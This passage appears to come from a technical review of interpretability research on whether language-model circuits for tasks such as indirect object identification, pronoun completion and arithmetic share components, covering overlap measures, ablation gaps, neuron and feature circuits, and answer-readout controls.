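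The last sentence has the same words and grammar in both prompts, and "Mary" is the right name in both. The first question puts the recipient in focus, and the second the giver. Researchers could find a circuit for each version by swapping the repeated name, then compare the overlap between these circuits with the overlap between two circuits found from separate halves of the same version. The questions also differ in one word, so another pair, such as "received" and "got", would show how much a change of word matters when the focus stays the same.

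Putting the same questions before a pronoun task would test whether information structure affects how much the circuits share. If the IOI and pronoun circuits overlapped more when both prompts put the same person in focus, information structure would help explain which tasks share components.

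## Whether shared components are specific to related tasks

Some components appear in the circuit for almost every task, so any overlap between the IOI and pronoun circuits might have nothing to do with names, people or grammar. Overlap between the circuits for two related tasks is therefore informative only if it exceeds the overlap between circuits for unrelated tasks.

Li and Subramani raise this objection to earlier work on reuse, including the comparison of IOI with the colour task. They argue that such studies treat shared components as a sign of a shared algorithm without ruling out that every task needs those components.

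### Six tasks in five models

Li and Subramani compared six tasks, most of which have little in common:

- **Addition:** "Compute: 47 + 63 ="
- **Boolean logic:** "Evaluate: true and (false or true) ="
- **IOI**
- **Colour questions:** a passage describes coloured objects, and the model picks the letter of the right colour
- **ARC Easy and ARC Challenge:** two sets of multiple-choice science exam questions

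The models were Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-3B, each with and without instruction tuning, and Qwen3-4B. The researchers scored components with two methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP). For each method, they selected the highest-scoring 10% of components on each of 1,000 prompts per task. A task's circuit consists of the components selected for at least half of its prompts.

The circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56 under EAP-IG and about 0.38 under RelP. In Gemma 2, EAP-IG found identical circuits for IOI and Boolean logic. If these were the only results, an overlap of 0.56 between IOI and pronouns would not be evidence that related tasks share more components than unrelated ones.

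Some of this overlap may come from the search method, since the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an overlap index of only 0.23. EAP-IG tends strongly to select MLP blocks whatever the task, and there are few of them.

The circuits for the two ARC tasks, which are related, still had the highest overlap, between 0.76 and 0.96. So the overlap between circuits of heads and MLP blocks does reflect how similar two tasks are, but it is high for any two tasks.

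### Removing another task's circuit

The stronger part of the objection is Li and Subramani's finding that removing a task's own circuit hurt performance on that task barely more than removing another task's circuit did. The gap averaged 0.7 percentage points under EAP-IG and 5.4 under RelP.

However, these circuits contain a large part of the model. The table compares each gap with the share of the model's MLP blocks that an average circuit contains. The shares are approximate and follow from the circuit sizes and compositions in the paper:

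| Model | MLP blocks in circuit, EAP-IG | Gap, EAP-IG | MLP blocks in circuit, RelP | Gap, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 83% | 0.4 | 31% | 13.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 86% | 1.1 | 33% | 13.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 71% | −0.6 | 67% | 0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B Instruct | 78% | 0.2 | 77% | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 90% | 2.7 | 68% | −1.0 |

A model that loses two thirds of its MLP blocks will probably fail at almost any task, whichever task the circuit came from. The near-zero gaps may therefore reflect the amount of damage more than any sharing between the tasks. The gap was small wherever the circuits contained two thirds of the blocks, and it rose to about 13 points in the two cases where they contained only a third. Both of those cases involve versions of Gemma 2 2B, so something else about that model could explain the larger gap.

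Li and Subramani also removed the common and the exclusive components of each pair of circuits separately, counting only components selected on every prompt. Removing the common components caused the largest drop on every task except addition. For most tasks, removing the exclusive components hurt other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more. Without the components exclusive to addition, however, the model lost 95% of its accuracy on addition but only 25% on the other tasks. Circuits at this level can therefore isolate something specific to a task, although they did so for only one of the six tasks.

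### Neurons and features

Two tasks can use the same MLP block in different ways. Gemma 2 2B has 234 attention heads and MLP blocks, and the MLP blocks contain 239,616 neurons, so a shared block may contain separate neurons for each task. When Li and Subramani repeated the search with neurons as the unit, the specificity gap rose to 29.4 points under EAP-IG and 26.8 under RelP. The circuits for different tasks hardly overlapped (an index of at most 0.19), except those for the two ARC tasks (0.35 to 0.56).

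Setting a unit to zero can put the model in a state that never occurs normally, and Hanna and colleagues warn that this may cause damage unrelated to the unit's role. Li and Subramani therefore repeated the experiment using average activations instead of zeros. The gaps were 1.6 and 6.9 points for components and 36.1 and 30.7 points for neurons, so the contrast between them does not depend on using zero.

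Neuron circuits have a different weakness: they vary from prompt to prompt. Under EAP-IG, the task circuit typically covered 88.6% of the components selected for a single prompt, but only 3.9% of the neurons. If two addition problems use mostly different neurons, low overlap between addition and IOI is weak evidence that the model treats those tasks differently. High overlap, as between the ARC tasks, is more informative.

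The neuron results are even less useful for linguistic tasks. IOI was the only linguistic task of the six, and removing its neuron circuit did not change the model's accuracy on IOI. This would be expected if the model chooses between the names mainly through attention heads, as GPT-2 small does, because the neuron circuits contain no attention heads.

Li and Subramani then used sparse autoencoder features, which are learned directions, as the unit in Gemma 2 2B. Feature circuits were about ten times smaller than neuron circuits but otherwise behaved much like them:

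| Unit in Gemma 2 2B | Average coverage of a single prompt's circuit | Specificity gap, as a share of normal accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 91% or more on every task | −0.2% |
| Neurons | 9.4% | 29.7% |
| Features | 17.3% | 28.3% |

The IOI result helps explain why. Removing the 256 features common to at least half of the IOI prompts left accuracy at 100%. But removing the features selected for each prompt cut the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, making that name at least 160,000 times less probable. Li and Subramani conclude that the common features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between prompts.

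Counting common features could therefore miss a mechanism that works the same way on every prompt but handles a different name each time. DAS is better suited to finding such a mechanism because it searches for one direction that works across many prompts, but it has the same risks as any trained method.

### The components that all six tasks use

Of the 17 components that all six tasks share in Llama-3.2-3B, 14 are MLP blocks. Li and Subramani suggest that these blocks do general work, such as storing knowledge and converting words into a usable form, but they did not examine the blocks individually.

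The three attention heads attend to different tokens from the last position. Head 4.10 gives 76% of its attention to the beginning-of-text token, which usually means that a head is doing little. Head 9.21 divides its attention between that token and the rest of the prompt, and favours the answer letters in multiple-choice questions. Head 15.18 attends to the tokens that matter for the task, giving 47% of its attention to the names in IOI, 34% to the digits in addition and 47% to the words "true" and "false" in Boolean logic.

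On an indirect object identification (IOI) prompt, head 15.18 could easily be mistaken for a name mover. Attention alone doesn't show what the head writes, but its behaviour on addition shows why it is risky to name a head after the first task in which researchers find it. Researchers would learn very little about pronouns from finding the same head in a pronoun circuit.

### What the objection means for attention heads

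Part of the objection does not apply to the 78% overlap that Merullo and colleagues found between IOI and the colour task. They searched only for attention heads, so the overlap cannot come from the MLP blocks that dominate the common set in Llama-3.2-3B. They also included comparison tasks, which had far less overlap.

Li and Subramani's data allow an estimate of how many heads IOI shares with an average task. Their IOI circuit in Llama-3.2-3B has about 39 heads and 21 MLP blocks, and it shares an average of 28 components with each of the other five circuits. On average, between 14 and about 18 of these are MLP blocks, because all six circuits contain the same 14 and the circuits' sizes allow at most about 18 in common. The other 10 to 14 are heads, which gives an index of roughly 0.14 to 0.22 for heads alone. Random sets of heads would have an index of about 0.03.

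Unrelated tasks share more heads than expected by chance, but far fewer than IOI and the colour task share in GPT-2 Medium. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different models and search methods, but it suggests that a general need for the same components explains only a small part of the 78% overlap. Redirecting the inhibition heads tested how heads influence each other, and the result is also harder to explain by components that every task needs.

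The studies of filler-gap sentences in Pythia 1B and of agreement units also compared unrelated constructions. In both studies, related constructions had more in common than unrelated ones. The objection that shared components may not be specific to related tasks applies more strongly to a pronoun circuit that researchers have not compared with anything else.

The six tasks also cannot be used to measure how much two linguistic tasks share beyond this baseline, because they include no other linguistic task closely related to IOI. Li and Subramani add that they tested no model above 4 billion parameters, and that larger models may have room for more distinct circuits.

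### Linguistic tasks against reasoning and facts

Hanna and colleagues asked whether linguistic tasks have more in common with each other than with other tasks, a question they took from neuroscience. According to the research they cite, one network in the human brain responds to both grammar and word meaning, but not to mathematics, music or reasoning about what other people think. They note that some neuroscientists dispute this.

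They compared five "formal" tasks, which require correct grammar and word use, with five "functional" tasks, which require abilities such as reasoning, recalling facts or keeping track of a situation. If language models had something like the brain's language network, the circuits for formal tasks would overlap strongly with each other and weakly with the circuits for functional tasks.

Only the second half of this prediction held, since formal circuits overlapped little even with each other. When tested for cross-task faithfulness, however, circuits from each group performed other tasks in their own group better than tasks in the other group. Hanna and colleagues conclude that the models have no single network for formal tasks, although these tasks may share some mechanisms.

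The low overlap between Hanna and colleagues' circuits seems to contradict the high overlap between Li and Subramani's. Much of the difference is probably because Hanna and colleagues looked for small sets of connections, while Li and Subramani counted attention heads and MLP blocks.

Pronoun completion is in the formal group and IOI is in the functional group. If the group averages held for these tasks, a pronoun circuit would do better on verb agreement than on IOI. But a group average is weak evidence about any one pair, and a formal task and a functional task could still share more components than most pairs do.

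### Arithmetic with and without calculation

*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (October 2026) narrows the comparison to language and arithmetic, which makes it possible to vary the wording and the task separately. Six of its ten tasks serve this purpose:

| Task | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate with digits | 2 * 1 + 3 | 5 |
| Calculate with words | two times one plus three | five |
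| Spell out a formula | 2 * 1 + 3 | two times one plus three |
| Write a formula | two times one plus three | 2 * 1 + 3 |
| Find the first step of a calculation | 6 + 2 * 5 | 2 * 5 |
| Find the head word of the smallest phrase | many students study | students |

The other tasks are word problems, verb agreement, choosing a pronoun to match a name ("she" after "Maria said that"), and naming a category ("flower" after "Roses, and other"). The researchers used EAP-IG to find circuits in five models with up to 8 billion parameters. Each circuit contains 2.5% of its model's connections.

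In Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, most pairs of circuits overlapped little. The overlap was relatively high between the two calculation tasks, which use different vocabulary, and between the two conversion tasks. It was lower between calculating "2 * 1 + 3" and spelling it out, although both prompts contain the same formula. Overlap therefore depended more on what the model had to do with an expression than on how the expression was written.

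The three sentence-completion tasks (agreement, pronouns and categories) could be performed relatively well with each other's circuits but poorly with arithmetic circuits. The two tasks about structure were the most demanding test, because finding the first step of a calculation resembles finding the smallest phrase in a sentence. Neither task's circuit could perform the other task.

Linguistic tasks have more in common with each other than with arithmetic, at least in cross-task faithfulness. The wording of the prompts could partly explain this. The three sentence-completion prompts are ordinary phrases, while most arithmetic prompts are explicit requests of the form "The answer to … is". The phrase task also uses a request, and the researchers do not list it among the linguistic tasks that support each other. In some models, the phrase task's circuit clustered near the circuit for the first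 step of a calculation, despite poor transfer between them.

Circuit size also affects how well a circuit for one task performs another. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for spelling out a formula could also do calculations reasonably well. The researchers suspect that this circuit, which contained 2.5% of the model's connections, was larger than spelling requires. When they kept only as many connections as each task needed in Qwen3-8B, cross-task faithfulness generally fell and the separation between language and arithmetic remained clear.

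The results are more reliable for some models than for others. Qwen3-1.7B chose the right verb in 43.2% of agreement prompts and the right category in 29.6%, so its circuits for these tasks describe behaviour that is often wrong. Models also differed in how their circuits grouped. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the average similarities between models were between 0.45 and 0.63, but individual pairs ranged from 0.20 to 1.

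The researchers add that low overlap in connections does not make the circuits independent, because a small number of connections may account for much of the model's performance on several tasks.

### When tasks share only the answer step

Two tasks can also appear related because they have the same kind of answer. For example, the model may decide between "yes" and "no" in entirely different ways for the two tasks but use the same late components to turn each decision into a word. This last step is called the readout. Patching will find these components in both tasks, and removing them will damage performance on both.

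In Li and Subramani's multiple-choice tasks, the colour questions require finding a colour in a passage, while the ARC questions require knowledge of science. Under RelP, the colour circuit nevertheless had an overlap of 0.46 to 0.86 with the ARC circuits. Li and Subramani connect this overlap to the shared format. The prompt pairs probably contribute too. In all three tasks, the altered prompt keeps the question but reorders the options, so the correct letter changes. Comparing the two prompts therefore reveals much more about how the model finds the right letter than about how it determines the answer.

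In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) encountered the same problem in an experiment on weighing evidence. They gave Pythia-410M sequences of the symbols B and C and measured how the number of Bs changed the model's preference between two answer words, neither of which was correct. They then selected the attention heads responsible for the effect.

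To test whether these heads matter in ordinary language, the researchers wrote sets of 16 reports about two opposite states, such as an item being open or closed, and asked the model whether more reports supported one state than the other. It answered 77% of these questions correctly. Removing eight heads selected on symbols, with "yes" and "no" as the answer words, lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points. Removing random heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.8 points, and removing eight heads selected on the reports themselves lowered it by 15.2 points.

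Transfer occurs between the two tasks, but both have "yes" or "no" answers, so it may come from shared components that produce the answer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their results "do not distinguish shared evidence processing from shared answer readout".

Another of their experiments suggests that readout accounts for part of the effect. They selected heads with "various" and "successful" as the answer words, then kept the symbols but changed the answers. The table shows how much of the effect of the symbol counts disappeared when they removed heads:

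| Answer words | Heads selected for these words | Heads selected for "various" and "successful" | Overlap of the two sets (Jaccard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes / no | 81% | 77% | 0.61 |
| A / B | 86% | 70% | 0.39 |
| cat / dog | 64% | 38% | 0.24 |

With "cat" and "dog" as the answer words and the same evidence, the original heads accounted for much less of the effect, so some of them must depend on the answer words. But removing the original heads still eliminated 38% of the effect, compared with at most about 8% for random heads, so part of what they do carries over to unrelated words.

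### Separating the readout from the reasoning

Researchers can separate the two by changing the answers without changing what decides them, and the reverse. The following prompts illustrate this for pronouns:

| Prompts | Answers | What decides the answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Maria said that" / "Mark said that" | she / he | the gender the name implies |
| "Maria hurt" / "Mark hurt" | herself / himself | the gender the name implies |
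| The opposite of "he" is / The opposite of "she" is | she / he | the quoted word |

A head that matters for the first two rows but not the third probably helps retrieve the person's gender. A head that matters for the first and third but not the second probably helps produce "she" or "he". The test is imperfect because a model may represent "she" and "herself" similarly, so one readout could serve both.

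Some studies include such controls. In the arithmetic tasks, the answers change from digits to words while the calculation stays the same, and some tasks require number words without any calculation. The filler-gap experiments in Pythia 1.4B included sentences with the same choice of answers but no filler, and the results ruled out shared answers as the full explanation.

Intervening earlier in the prompt also helps. A readout takes place at the last position, just before the answer. Li and colleagues selected their heads by intervening there, which made them especially likely to find readout components. When they altered the same heads' outputs at the positions of the symbols, the effect of the symbol counts hardly changed. These heads therefore act mainly at the last position, and Li and colleagues recommend examining what the model computes at earlier ones. In IOI, an intervention at the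 second "John" affects how the model detects the repeated name. If the same heads detected a repeated person in a pronoun sentence, a common way of producing the answer could not explain the overlap.

IOI and pronoun completion have different answer words, which makes it less likely that their circuits overlap only because their outputs are similar, but does not rule this out. A head that attends to "Mary" might raise the logits of both "Mary" and "her". Finding that head in both circuits would show that the final step is similar in the two tasks, but not whether the model selects Mary in the same way.

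### Reuse as a way to generalise

Li and Subramani treat a lack of specificity as a limitation of circuits, but they also defend it. They suggest that training may favour operations that work in many contexts, whereas the criticism assumes that every task should have its own circuit. Their example is in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. This probably works because the model can apply familiar operations, such as finding an item and linking it to another, to material it has never seen. On this view, the components that all tasks share are worth studying in their own right. The mover heads, which help with names, colours and capital cities, fit this account.

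Li and Subramani did not test whether reusing components helps models generalise, and they leave open whether high reuse on one task predicts success on related ones. Their closest evidence comes from copies of OLMo-2-1B saved at different stages of training. The share of components that recurred across prompts for the same task was highest early in training and then fell. This is weak evidence either way, because it concerns only prompts within one task and because the model performed near chance on several of the tasks for most of training.
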